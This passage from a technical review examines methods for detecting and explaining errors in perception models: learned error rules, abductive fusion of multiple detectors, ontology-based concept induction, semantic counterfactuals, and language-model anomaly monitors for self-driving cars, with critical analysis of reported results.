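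An image labelled "self-propelled artillery" and "T-14" breaks the rules for both labels. This is a conflict in de Kleer and Williams's sense, so it doesn't identify which label is wrong. In a similar example from Shakarian and colleagues, a model labels a car both "toyota" and "us", and a rule rejects "toyota", though "us" could equally be the mistake.

This matters for their claim about new environments. They call a condition distribution invariant if it remains error detecting across a whole range of settings, and they consider it clear that logical inconsistency qualifies. But suppose that in fog 100 images get contradictory labels, and the coarse label is the wrong one in 95 of them. If 90% of all fine labels are correct, deleting the fine labels of those 100 images would lower precision, because only 5% of them are wrong, compared with 10% of fine labels overall. A contradiction proves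 that at least one label is wrong, but deleting the fine label improves precision only if fine labels are wrong more often in contradictions than they are overall.

Kricheli and colleagues compared their rules with those chosen by the earlier method and with a neural network that they trained to predict errors directly. The F1 scores for errors were:

| Images | Neural network | Earlier rules | New rules |
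|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 69.0% | 72.8% | 77.8% |
| OpenImage, 36 classes | 63.7% | 46.5% | 65.8% |

The readable rules did best on all three, which is encouraging. But their candidate conditions included the predictions of additional classifiers, while the competing network received only the images.

Those additional classifiers probably accounted for most of the detected errors. Of the 1,621 test images of military vehicles, only 126 had contradictory labels, while about 740 had a wrong fine label. Contradictions can therefore reveal at most 17% of the errors in the fine labels, and at most about 8% in the other two collections. Detecting so few errors could not produce an F1 of 83%, so most of the detected errors must have met some other condition, such as a second network choosing a different label.

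Both kinds of condition are readable, but an engineer learns different things from them. When a rule fires, the engineer sees the predicted class, the condition and how often such predictions were wrong in the training data. If the condition is a tall box, the engineer can look through the tall objects labelled "cone" and perhaps find that the detector mistakes pedestrians in orange jackets for cones. If the condition is that a second network disagrees, the engineer learns only that the image is worth checking. Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive AI*, describe an explanation of the errors as a by-product of the method, but a condition can accompany errors without explaining them. A rule based on dusk, for example, may flag many wrong labels because the people who wear orange jackets work at dusk, in which case better night cameras would not reduce the errors.

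The rules can also help repair the classifier. Kricheli and colleagues retrained their classifier with a penalty for breaking the learned rules about coarse and fine labels. Its accuracy on fine labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4% for military vehicles, but only from 85.8% to 86.3% on ImageNet.

### Why finding an error is easier than correcting it

A correction rule replaces the rejected label with another, for example "if the model predicts toyota and us, change toyota to dodge". Xi and colleagues found that correction improved accuracy surprisingly little. For one network, the detection rules caught 98% of the errors, but correction left its accuracy unchanged at 75.5%. The other two networks gained just over one percentage point each.

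Suppose the six errors among the ten "cones" with tall boxes are four pedestrians and two bollards. Changing all ten labels to "pedestrian" leaves four correct, the same number as before. It also lowers the precision of the pedestrian class, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are right, if that share is 90% to begin with, because only 40% of the added labels are right. Shakarian and colleagues prove that, in general, relabelling cannot raise the precision of the new class unless the share of relabelled objects that belong to it exceeds its current precision.

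The alternative is to leave the object unlabeled, as Xi and colleagues do by treating a deleted label as "unknown". This is safe only if the rest of the system treats unknown objects as possible hazards, which Uber's software in Tempe did not do.

### Six detectors and one set of labels

In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) use several detectors to recover some of the recall lost to detection rules, since one detector may correctly label what another gets wrong. They trained six detectors on simulated aerial images of a city, each in a single condition: rain, snow, fog, dust, falling maple leaves or clear weather. The detectors recognise pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction. The 15 test sets mix the weather conditions, so every detector is tested on scenes unlike those it was trained on.

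Each detector first gets its own error rules, learned from its own training data. The program then performs abduction, a search for a hypothesis that fits the observations. Each hypothesis is a list of which detectors to trust about which classes, made up of 6 × 4 = 24 yes-or-no decisions. The only constraint is that one object cannot belong to two classes. The program looks for the list that keeps the most labels while the rate of contradictions stays below a limit, δ.

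Suppose there are only two detectors, three objects and a limit of zero:

| Object | Fog detector | Dust detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicle | vehicle |
| 2 | pedestrian | vehicle |
| 3 | pedestrian | nothing |

If the program accepts every detection, object 2 gets contradictory labels. If it rejects the fog detector's pedestrian detections, only objects 1 and 2 keep a label. If it rejects the dust detector's vehicle detections, all three objects keep one, because the fog detector also reports the vehicle at object 1. The program therefore rejects the dust detector's vehicle detections and labels object 2 a pedestrian.

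This reasoning does not use object 2's appearance. The program maximises the number of labels, whether or not they are correct, and relies on the error rules to have removed most of the bad ones beforehand. Leiva and colleagues justify this by assuming that the detectors are well trained. They solve the problem exactly with integer programming, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no decisions, or approximately with a faster greedy search. If an object still has two labels at the end, the program keeps the one with the higher confidence score.

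The exact method had or tied for the highest F1 score on all 15 test sets. On average it beat the best single detector by 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. These are relative gains on low scores. In one of the hardest weather mixtures, for example, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The method beat a majority vote by much more, but the vote was a surprisingly weak baseline that scored lower on average than the individual detectors.

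In the test, the program also used the true boxes to decide which detections referred to the same object. A real drone in a new environment would not have those boxes, so the program would have to determine without them whether two overlapping detections are one vehicle or two.

### Distances in place of written conditions

In 2025, the detectors' error rules still needed conditions that people had to write, such as whether the centre of a pedestrian's box lies on the street, or whether a box's size is far from the average for its class. Checking the first condition requires a map of which pixels are street, which may not be available for a disaster area. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) replaced the written conditions with a learned score.

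The score comes from the detector's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 1,024, that represents an object in the network shortly before the network assigns a label. For each detector, a program sorts the training embeddings of each class into three clusters and stores the centre of each cluster, which gives 12 centres for the four classes. For each new object, the program measures the distance from its embedding to all 12 centres. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, converts these distances into a probability that the label is wrong. The rule fires if the probability exceeds a threshold.

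With the same abduction step afterwards, the new rules gave almost exactly the same results as the written ones, with F1 scores that differed by less than 0.002. The averages over the 15 test sets were as follows, although the columns are not directly comparable because the 2026 tests used newer detectors and looser matching to the true boxes:

| Average F1 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.42 | 0.55 |
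| Majority or plurality vote | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Abduction, exact | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Abduction, greedy | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Abduction no longer has an advantage over voting. The 2026 vote counts only the detectors that detected the object. A version that also counts "no detection" as a vote scored only 0.46, so the 2025 vote may have scored poorly because of how it handled missed objects. On real photographs from an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, abduction again tied with voting, at 0.67, and the infrared detector alone scored 0.68. The two detectors rarely contradicted each other on these photographs, so the program had few conflicts to resolve, and it finds no inconsistency when both detectors make the same mistake.

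Abduction did better than voting when Leiva and colleagues simulated an adversary who makes three of the six detectors give an object the same wrong label. When this happened to 90% of the objects, the exact method averaged 0.42 and the vote averaged 0.35. Leiva and colleagues designed the attack to defeat voting, so other attacks might produce a smaller gap.

It is less clear how much the error rules contribute to these results. The random forests caught only 19% of the errors on average, and 74% of their flags were right. In one test set, the learned and written rules together flagged 8,673 detections, but both sets flagged only 405 of them (4.7%). The two sets still led to the same F1 score, perhaps because they are equally good or because the score barely depends on which objects they flag. Running the program with no error rules, or with random flags, would help distinguish these explanations.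 Before the main comparison, the researchers also used the true boxes to remove detections of objects that did not exist, and they list avoiding this step as future work.

A person can still read parts of the 2026 system, such as the constraint that an object has only one class and the list of which detectors the program trusts about which classes. The error rule now has the form "the fog detector reports a pedestrian, and the error probability is at least 0.7", where 0.7 is an example threshold. The probability comes from 12 distances between lists of 1,024 numbers and from the votes of many decision trees. An engineer could look at the training images closest to each cluster centre and might notice that the "pedestrian" resembles a group of small vehicles, but the rule does not provide that interpretation.

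In these experiments, the written conditions did not reduce accuracy. They do take work to write and extra data to check, which is a good reason to drop them in an unfamiliar place but a weaker one for a car that drives the same streets every day. If the random forest were used to find errors and the written conditions to explain them, most of the forest's flags would have no written explanation. In the test set with 405 shared flags, the forest's rules flagged 3,752 detections, so a written condition would have been available for only about one in nine.

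## Explaining a classifier's errors in the terms of an ontology

Writing conditions by hand takes work, and nobody can read the distances that replaced them. An ontology can also supply conditions, because it contains thousands of named categories that a program can try. Two methods use an ontology this way, and both start from a classifier's outputs on many images and from annotations, usually made by people, that list the objects in each image. Concept induction searches for a description that fits one group of images, such as those the classifier got wrong, and excludes another group. A semantic counterfactual is the smallest change to an image's triples that leads to an image with a different label.

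### Six photographs of warehouses

Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, tried concept induction on six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with annotated objects. Three show outdoor warehouses and serve as positive examples, which the description must fit. Three show indoor warehouses and serve as negative examples, which it must exclude. The researchers kept these objects:

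| Photograph | Objects |
|---|---|
| P1 (outdoor) | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| P2 (outdoor) | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| P3 (outdoor) | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| N1 (indoor) | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| N2 (indoor) | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| N3 (indoor) | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

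They linked each object to the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which has about 25,000 terms, and added a term wherever SUMO had no match. The window in P1 becomes two triples, (P1, contains, window-1) and (window-1, IsA, window).

A program named DL-Learner then looked for expressions that are true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, preferring short ones. "Contains a window" meets both conditions. "Contains a door" fails because P2 has no door, and "contains a box" fails because N2 has one.

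DL-Learner returned ten solutions. Five use the annotators' words: the photograph contains a window, a road or a building, or it contains no floor or no ceiling. The other five use broader categories from SUMO, such as "land transitway", which covers roads. The oddest is "contains a self-connected object", meaning one that does not consist of disconnected parts. An ordinary shelf fits that definition as well as a road does, so this expression can exclude the indoor photographs only because of where shelves and ceilings are in the hierarchy.

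All ten expressions separate the photographs perfectly, so there is no reason in the data to prefer "window" to "no ceiling". With so few photographs, some expressions will also fit by chance. A category with a 50% chance of appearing in each photograph has a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3%, of separating the two groups by its presence or absence. Among 100 unrelated categories, about three would do so.

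The experiment also used the scene labels that came with the photographs in place of a neural network's outputs, so it shows that the search works but cannot show what a network has learned.

Four further tests on small sets of photographs show how much the result depends on the ontology and the annotations. The expression "contains no furniture" was not enough to separate warehouses from workrooms, because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. DL-Learner proposed "contains a sentient agent" to separate markets from warehouses and workrooms. Every market photograph shows people, but one warehouse photograph also shows a man driving a forklift. The expression worked only because the annotations omitted him.

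Explaining errors takes only a different choice of examples. Suppose a classifier labels three horses "zebra", one behind a railing, one beside a fence and one at a gate, and correctly labels three other horses with no such thing nearby. A common score for an expression is its coverage, the share of all the examples that it places on the right side:

coverage = (positive examples it fits + negative examples it excludes) / all examples.

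"Contains a railing" fits one of the three errors and excludes all three correct images, so it handles four of the six images correctly, a coverage of 67%. If the ontology records that railings, fences and gates are all barriers, "contains a barrier" has a coverage of 100%. This condition is available even though no annotator entered the word "barrier". With the learned error rules, an engineer would have had to think of it as a candidate condition.

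### Labels for hidden neurons

Pascal Hitzler, one of Sarker's co-authors, and his group later applied the same search to hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and output. For every image, each neuron produces a number called its activation. An ontology category that fits the images that produce a high activation becomes the neuron's label.

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) trained a standard image network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. It reached 86% accuracy on validation images. They examined the 64 neurons in a layer near the output, where neurons tend to correspond to objects rather than lines or textures. They ran 1,370 images through the network and, for each neuron, used the images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation as positive examples and those that produced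 at most 20% as negative examples. The ontology was a hierarchy of about two million categories derived from Wikipedia.

Every published label had a coverage of at least 96%, but this is weak evidence that the labels are good because the negative examples far outnumber the positive ones. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, an expression that fits no image has a coverage of 99%.

Dalal and colleagues therefore checked the labels on new images. They searched Google Images for each label, ran 80% of the results through the network and kept the remaining 20% for a statistical test. If at least 80% of the images found with a label activated its neuron, they considered the label confirmed. Four neurons illustrate the range of results:

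| Label | Coverage | Images found with this label that activate the neuron | Images found with other labels that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 99.4% | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| building | 99.7% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| central reservation | 98.6% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| fire hydrant | 99.0% | 5.7% | 13.2% |

The check was necessary, since the "fire hydrant" neuron is less likely to activate for fire hydrants than for other things. Of the 64 neurons, 20 had a confirmed label. On the reserved images, 19 of these 20, all except "building", had significantly higher activations for their own label than for others.

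The percentages almost certainly count any activation above zero, although the table captions say an image must produce at least 80% of a neuron's maximum to count. For the neuron labelled "shower stall, cistern", 54% of the other images in the statistical test count as activating it, and the median activation across all those other images is only 0.32. The threshold therefore cannot be above 0.32, which is far below 80% of the maximum, since images of shower stalls averaged 5.26. The average activations are better evidence than the percentages. For the crosswalk neuron, they were 4.17 for images of crosswalks and 0.67 for all other images.

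As with the monitors' false alarms, the rarity of crosswalks also matters. If 5% of all images showed a crosswalk, only about 14% of the images that activate this neuron would show one.

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words. The language model GPT-4 received the lists of objects in the positive and negative examples and proposed what set them apart. GPT-4's labels passed both checks for 25 neurons, concept induction's for 19 and CLIP-Dissect's for 8. Dalal and colleagues still rank concept induction first because its labels repeat less. They count 19 different labels for it and 12 for GPT-4, although their published lists appear to contain 18 and 14. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "bathroom" and "kitchen", also just name the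 scenes that the classifier was trained to recognise, so they reveal little about how it recognises them.

Labelling neurons one at a time also misses information that is spread across several. In a separate test, Dalal and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect a concept from all 64 activations together. These classifiers recognised fire hydrants with at least 92% accuracy, although the neuron labelled as detecting them had failed badly.

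The newest study, *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026), repeated the procedure with a different network and SUN2012, another collection of scenes. Of the 64 neurons, 32 had a confirmed label, and 29 of those passed the statistical test. The labels are again far from exclusive. The neuron labelled "fence" activated for 99% of the fence images but also for 78% of the others. Six neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", which is nearly the name of one of the ten scenes the network had to recognise. Another is labelled "broccoli, cheese", though none of the ten scenes is a food, so it may well correspond to something broader about kitchens or dining tables.

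Neither study measured how much a labelled neuron contributes to the network's output. If a network mistakes a street for a highway while its crosswalk neuron is active, we can't tell from the label alone whether that neuron made the output "highway" more likely, made it less likely or had no effect. Finding out requires changing the neuron's activation and rerunning the rest of the network, which is one of the general tests of faithfulness.

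### The cheapest edit to a scene

An engineer with a single wrong label may want to know what change would have made the classifier get it right. Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, put the question as "What has to change for this to be classified as X instead of Y?" They looked for the smallest change in concepts rather than in pixels, because a pixel change too slight for a person to see may be enough to alter a label, and so can be useless as an explanation.

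*Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) developed this into a general framework. The engineer chooses a set of annotated images, called the explanation dataset, and runs the classifier on all of them. To explain the label of one image, a program compares that image's triples with those of every image that received a different label, finds the image whose triples take the least editing to reach, and gives the list of edits as the explanation. The program does not alter any photographs or need access to the classifier's internals.

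The cost of replacing one category with another is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Suppose cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. Changing a cat to a dog then takes 2 steps, up to "mammal" and down to "dog". Changing a cat to an ant takes 4, through "mammal", "animal" and "insect".

Consider again the police horse that the classifier labels "zebra". Its annotations are horse, man, railing and road. In a small hierarchy, railings and fences are barriers, barriers are objects, men and women are persons, and objects and persons are things. Let the cost of deleting an item be its distance from "thing", at the top, which is 3 for a railing. The explanation dataset contains three images that the classifier labels "horse":

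| Image | Annotations | Edits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | horse, man, road | delete railing (3) | 3 |
| B | horse, woman, fence, road | man to woman (2), railing to fence (2) | 4 |
| C | horse, woman, road | man to woman (2), delete railing (3) | 5 |

The program chooses image A, so the explanation is that without the railing the classifier would have labelled the animal "horse".

Each counterfactual explains one image. To describe a classifier's behaviour more generally, Filandrianos and colleagues collected the counterfactuals for many images in one region of a dataset and used them to estimate a "global" explanation of what leads to a chosen label. They reported preliminary experiments on COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes.

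### From lists of objects to graphs

A list of the objects in an image can miss how they are related. A photograph of a cyclist wearing a helmet and one of a cyclist with a helmet hanging from the handlebars both contain a man, a bicycle and a helmet, so the edit cost between their lists is zero. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou et al., 2024) avoids this problem by representing each image as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations as links between them. The edit from the second photograph to the first then includes adding the relation "wearing". A graph can also distinguish an image of one cyclist from an image of twenty.

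Finding the smallest edit that turns one large graph into another can take impractically long. Dimitriou and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, so that graphs separated by small edits get similar lists. To find a counterfactual, the program looks for the nearest list that belongs to an image with a different label.

The main experiment used photographs of birds annotated with the colour, shape and pattern of each body part. The graph method needed 10.5 edits on average, compared with 11.7 for the method of Dervakos and colleagues and 13.1 for an earlier method that swaps image regions and needs access to the classifier. In a survey, engineering students preferred the graph method's counterfactual to that of Dervakos and colleagues in 49% of answers, preferred the latter in 19% and were undecided in 32%. When the comparison was with the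 region-swapping method, the figures were 48%, 26% and 25%.

In a second survey, people studied the explanations and then sorted new photographs into two classes. They were right 94% of the time, or 89% if they had studied only graphs and edits, without photographs. The published figure for the region-swapping method is 82%, but it comes from an earlier study with different participants, so the difference may not be due to the explanations alone. Both studies measured whether people could learn to tell two classes apart, which is easier to test than whether they can find a fault in the classifier.

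The counterfactual that the neural network retrieves is also rarely the one with the lowest edit distance. Its first choice matched the image with the lowest calculated distance only 19% of the time on the bird photographs, and 25% of the time on 500 densely annotated scenes from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people marked the objects and their relations. The average explanation on the Visual Genome scenes had 12.1 edits, compared with 12.2 for the method without graphs. Training the network on the birds took 32,691 seconds, which used up most of the time saved by not calculating the edit distances for all pairs directly (46,220 seconds), although later searches took a fraction of a second.

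Ten or twelve edits are a lot for one explanation. They list every annotated difference between the two images, though just one may have been enough to change the classifier's label. If a blackbird's counterfactual has a different beak, eye and wing, the engineer still doesn't know whether the beak alone would have changed the label. A larger explanation dataset would probably contain closer pairs with fewer differences, but somebody would have to annotate it. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, the amount of computing required. Its framework works at several levels of detail, from quick comparisons of concept sets to slower comparisons of full graphs, and adapts to the data and computing power available.

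### A railing in place of a shadow

In the example of the police horse, the presumed cause of the error is the striped shadow across the animal's flank. The annotations list objects, but usually not shadows. Concept induction therefore produced "barrier" and the counterfactual produced "railing", because things with bars tend to be nearby when a striped shadow falls on a horse. An engineer who believed these explanations might collect more training photographs of horses behind railings. Photographs taken on overcast days would contain no striped shadows and might not help.

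Image B should have made the engineer suspicious, since it contains a fence and the classifier still labelled the animal "horse". But the program reports only the smallest edit, which does not include the fence.

The difficulty affects anything the annotators left out, including texture, lighting, blur and the style of the picture. Dalal and colleagues found a probable case in the crosswalk images that failed to activate the crosswalk neuron. Most were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. "Photograph" was not an annotated object, so no label could have included it. Some images without a crosswalk did activate the neuron, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that other parts of the road may have been responsible.

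An explanation can also present a consequence of the error as its cause. Dimitriou and colleagues repeated an experiment by Dervakos and colleagues in which people had sorted photographs by hand into "driver" and "pedestrian", and software had supplied the annotations. The edits that turned pedestrians into drivers included adding (man, on, bike) and deleting (seat, on, bike). Dimitriou and colleagues attribute the deletion to the rider's body covering the seat. The people who sorted the photographs presumably looked for a rider and not for a hidden seat, yet both appear as edits. Other edits were too generic to be informative, which the researchers attribute to errors by the annotation software.

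These methods can reveal the cause of an error when the annotations include it. Dervakos and colleagues used counterfactuals to find a bias related to the patient's sex in the program that won a competition to detect Covid-19 from recordings of coughs. Dimitriou and colleagues found the same bias using graphs. The recordings came with information about the patients, including their sex. Without that entry, the methods could only have identified something that varies with sex, perhaps a symptom.

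Neither method warns the user when the triples omit the cause of an error. DL-Learner returns an approximate solution if it finds no exact one, and there is always a nearest image with a different label. But the data sometimes contain clear evidence of an omission. Suppose two images have identical triples but the classifier labels one correctly and the other incorrectly. No expression can separate them, and the edit cost between them is zero. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same pixels, the cause must be something the triples omit. A program could search for such pairs first and show them to an engineer, who might notice that one horse is in sunlight and the other in shade.

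The engineer can also add more kinds of annotation. In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) include colours, textures, materials and surroundings, and use CLIP instead of people to decide which images have them. For each class, their tool compares how often a concept occurs in the images with how often a simple classifier detects it from the activations in each layer of the network. If 90 of 100 husky photographs contain snow, the first figure is 0.9. A graph shows where both figures are high and where only one is. Somebody has to think of a concept such as "striped texture" or "striped shadow" to put it on the list, and CLIP has to recognise it. A concept can also be detectable in a layer without affecting the label.

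Another approach is to make the edits in the photograph and run the classifier again. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes edits one step at a time and makes them with an existing image generator. It works with any existing classifier and needs no access to its internals. The paper tests three kinds of classifier, including large models that process both images and language, and reports a gap between human reasoning and the models' behaviour. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a system with a classifier built into the image generator. Users can switch concepts on and off, and a mask limits the changes to the most relevant regions. The built-in classifier makes the edits more robust, but the explanations are about that classifier rather than one already installed in a car.

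Editing the photograph is a much stronger test than comparing two photographs that differ in many ways, but it can still attribute the shadow's effect to the railing. An image generator that has learned from ordinary photographs may remove the shadow along with the railing, because the two normally occur together. The label would then change to "horse", and the explanation would again be "railing". To separate the two effects, the engineer would have to request one edit that removes only the railing and another that removes only the shadow.

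## Language models as the source of common sense

An explanation built from stored triples can only use facts that someone has stored. A language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue any piece of writing, offers a way around this limit. A program describes the detected objects and their relations in a short text, then asks the model whether the scene makes sense and why. For example, nobody has to enter a triple about elephants on motorways, because people have written enough about both for the model to give a sensible answer.

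### From detected objects to a prompt

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor of this kind, built for a simulated car to catch "semantic anomalies", in which ordinary things appear in an unusual combination. In its two main examples, Tesla cars on real roads reacted to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and to pictures of stop signs on billboards. The labels in these cases are arguably correct, since a traffic light on a truck is still a traffic light, but the car is wrong to obey it.

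Twice a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. OWL-ViT, a detector that can search an image for any phrase, looks for a list of objects combined with places, such as "near the road".
2. A program inserts the phrases it finds into a prompt, the text that instructs the language model.
3. The model (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) answers four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it can cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
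4. The model labels each object, and then the whole scene, "normal" or "anomaly".

The prompt also contains a worked example, in which a pedestrian's bright green balloon is an anomaly because the car might mistake it for a green light. The language model alone does what Gilpin divided between ConceptNet, the rules and a script, and its output text is the only record of the reasoning.

### Fifty anomalies in a simulator

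Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in CARLA on 50 anomalies: stop signs on posters and billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant or a boat on the road. They ran it once with OWL-ViT's descriptions and once with true descriptions taken from the simulator:

| | Detector's descriptions | True descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies caught | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary observations flagged | 22% | 8% |
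| Ordinary observations flagged on normal drives past traffic lights | 46% | 15% |

Most of the mistakes therefore came from the detector. It sometimes misidentified a real stop sign as an image on a billboard, and the model reasonably flagged that description. But even when the descriptions were true, the model flagged 15% of observations, which at two observations per second means a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

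The scoring was lenient on the monitor because an anomaly counted as caught if the model flagged it at any moment while it was in view. A program that flagged 22% of observations at random would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The comparison with a standard measure of how unusual an image looks is more reassuring. That measure flagged 21% of ordinary observations, almost the same share, and caught only 48% of the anomalies.

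In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The model flagged 86% of the objects that resembled a block or bowl and 16% of the others, close to human judgement. But the warnings did not predict failure. With a lookalike on the table, the arm failed in 113 of the 216 flagged runs (52%) and in 23 of the 34 unflagged ones (68%). The arm also failed in about 30% of runs with no extra object, often for no clear reason. People could agree with a warning about a purple spatula resembling a purple block, and the arm might still fail for another reason.

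The monitor was also bad at detecting wrong labels. In the ordinary drives, it raised an alarm in 9% of cases where the car's own object detector was wrong and 42% of cases where it was right. SCOD, which estimates a network's uncertainty, caught 80% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 46%. The language model was at a disadvantage because it received OWL-ViT's phrases instead of the car's labels. With those labels it might have caught some absurd errors, but the text alone could not reveal a reasonable but incorrect label, such as "dog" for the cat on the sofa.

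### Giving the model the picture

Later researchers tried to eliminate the unreliable step of turning images into text. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) made the monitor faster but still needed true scene descriptions to overcome the detector's misclassifications. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it does not need a separate detector.

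Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, compared 33 such models on photographs from real roads. In their method, the model first describes the scene in four parts (the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and light). It then judges the scene from these descriptions and the photograph together. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results depended heavily on the input:

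| Input for the verdict | Accuracy | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and a yes-or-no question | 73% | 62% |
| One free description | 65% | 40% |
| Four-part description | 77% | 92% |
| Four-part description and photograph | 85% | 90% |

Organising the description helped more than adding the photograph. The photograph raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest open model in the comparison, only from 79% to 80%.

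The most accurate version gives no explanation. Brusnicki and colleagues trained a smaller model on labelled photographs to output only a verdict, and it reached 93.8% accuracy in 0.08 seconds per image. When they trained the same model to write a description before its verdict, it reached 83.7% and took almost 14 seconds. They suggest that this version needed more training because it had to learn two tasks. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also restricts its vision-language model to a single word, "Normal" or "Anomaly", so an engineer has to find the reasons for either system's verdicts some other way.

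In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) kept the explanation and judged the car's response instead of the scene. Their model first processes a short video that ends before the car reacts, and outputs the action the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a sentence about what the car did and applies a written rule. For example, if the scene requires a stop, the car must have stopped or waited.

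In one example, the word "STOP" appears on a billboard above a motorway. The model's explanation includes "Since it is only an image, it commands no action", and the expected action is to continue. The car brakes from about 45 mph to a standstill, so the verdict is "anomaly". A reader can check the expectation and the description of the car's motion separately. The expectation would be wrong if the billboard were a real sign, and the description would be wrong if the car had not stopped.

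On 235 video clips, this method was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged each video in one step. It caught 85 of the 110 anomalies, up from 59, but raised 15 false alarms, up from 9. Nearly all the difficulty lay in forming an acceptable expectation, because the model applied the rule correctly to 180 of the 181 clips for which it had one. In a variant with hand-picked cut-off times, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. The rule also treats "continue" and "slow" as compatible, so a car that should have slowed down but did not gets the verdict "normal".

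These results do not yet show that the system is ready for use in a real car. A video generator produced all the clips, and the median verdict took 47 seconds in the variant the researchers timed.

### Coverage against correctability

Language models cover far more common sense than a store of triples. Gilpin's triple-based monitor would accept an elephant crossing the street, as it would any other animal. Elhafsi and colleagues' language-model monitor caught all 15 strange objects without having a rule for any of them.

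In a text pipeline, however, the detector's list of phrases limits this coverage. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested OWL-ViT with four language models on 12 real scenes that had confused self-driving cars. Their list already contained phrases for the anomalies, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". Without that phrase, the detector might have reported only a truck and a traffic light, and the language model would have had little evidence of an anomaly. The paper also reports no results for ordinary scenes, so a model that always answered "anomaly" would have looked perfect.

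A mistake is much harder to remove from a language model than from ConceptNet, where an engineer can delete the false triple. Elhafsi and colleagues' model once flagged a building by the road because it might block the car's view, although it did not flag buildings described by the same phrase in other scenes.

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. Adejumo and colleagues added an instruction to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them, which raised the accuracy of the one-step method from 62.1% to 74.5%. They chose it from more than 30 wordings using the same 235 clips, so the gain would probably be smaller on new clips. An instruction also affects every scene, including those the model already judged correctly. Examples in a prompt can also have too much influence. Elhafsi and colleagues found that the model's justifications often closely followed the reasoning in the examples,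 with little analysis of the new scene.

Retraining is another option, but a correction may not carry over to other cases. When Adejumo and colleagues trained their model on some families of scenes and tested it on others, accuracy fell to about 73%, from 82.1% without the training. On variations of scenes from the training set, it reached 93.6%. An engineer who checked only the reported mistakes could therefore miss that the model had become worse on other families of scenes.

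Mahmud and colleagues discuss a compromise in which a program retrieves facts from an outside source and adds them to the model's input. People can then correct those facts without retraining the model. However, the program may still retrieve a fact that does not fit the scene, and the model's output may contradict the retrieved facts.

### The same scene with a different verdict

The order in which a prompt lists objects can change a language model's verdict. Elhafsi and colleagues rearranged the objects in the descriptions of two scenes that their model had misjudged, the building by the road and a stop sign on a billboard. Both verdicts became correct, but the engineer could not have known in advance which order to use. A rule-based monitor avoids this problem because a set of triples has no order, so it gives the same verdict every time unless someone changes its rules or knowledge.

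Even identical text can lead to different verdicts, because many systems choose among likely words at random. Adejumo and colleagues ran their method three times on 80 clips, changing only the random seed. It was right on 68, 68 and 64 clips, so its verdict changed on at least four. Fixing the seed can make the output repeatable, but it does not prevent the verdict from changing when a description is reordered or reworded.

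Replacing the model can change much more. Loukas and colleagues gave four models identical descriptions and asked each for a verdict and a confidence score. The confidence scores for "anomaly" in four of the scenes were:

| Scene | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train at a level crossing | 90% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| Stop signs printed on a truck | 90% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
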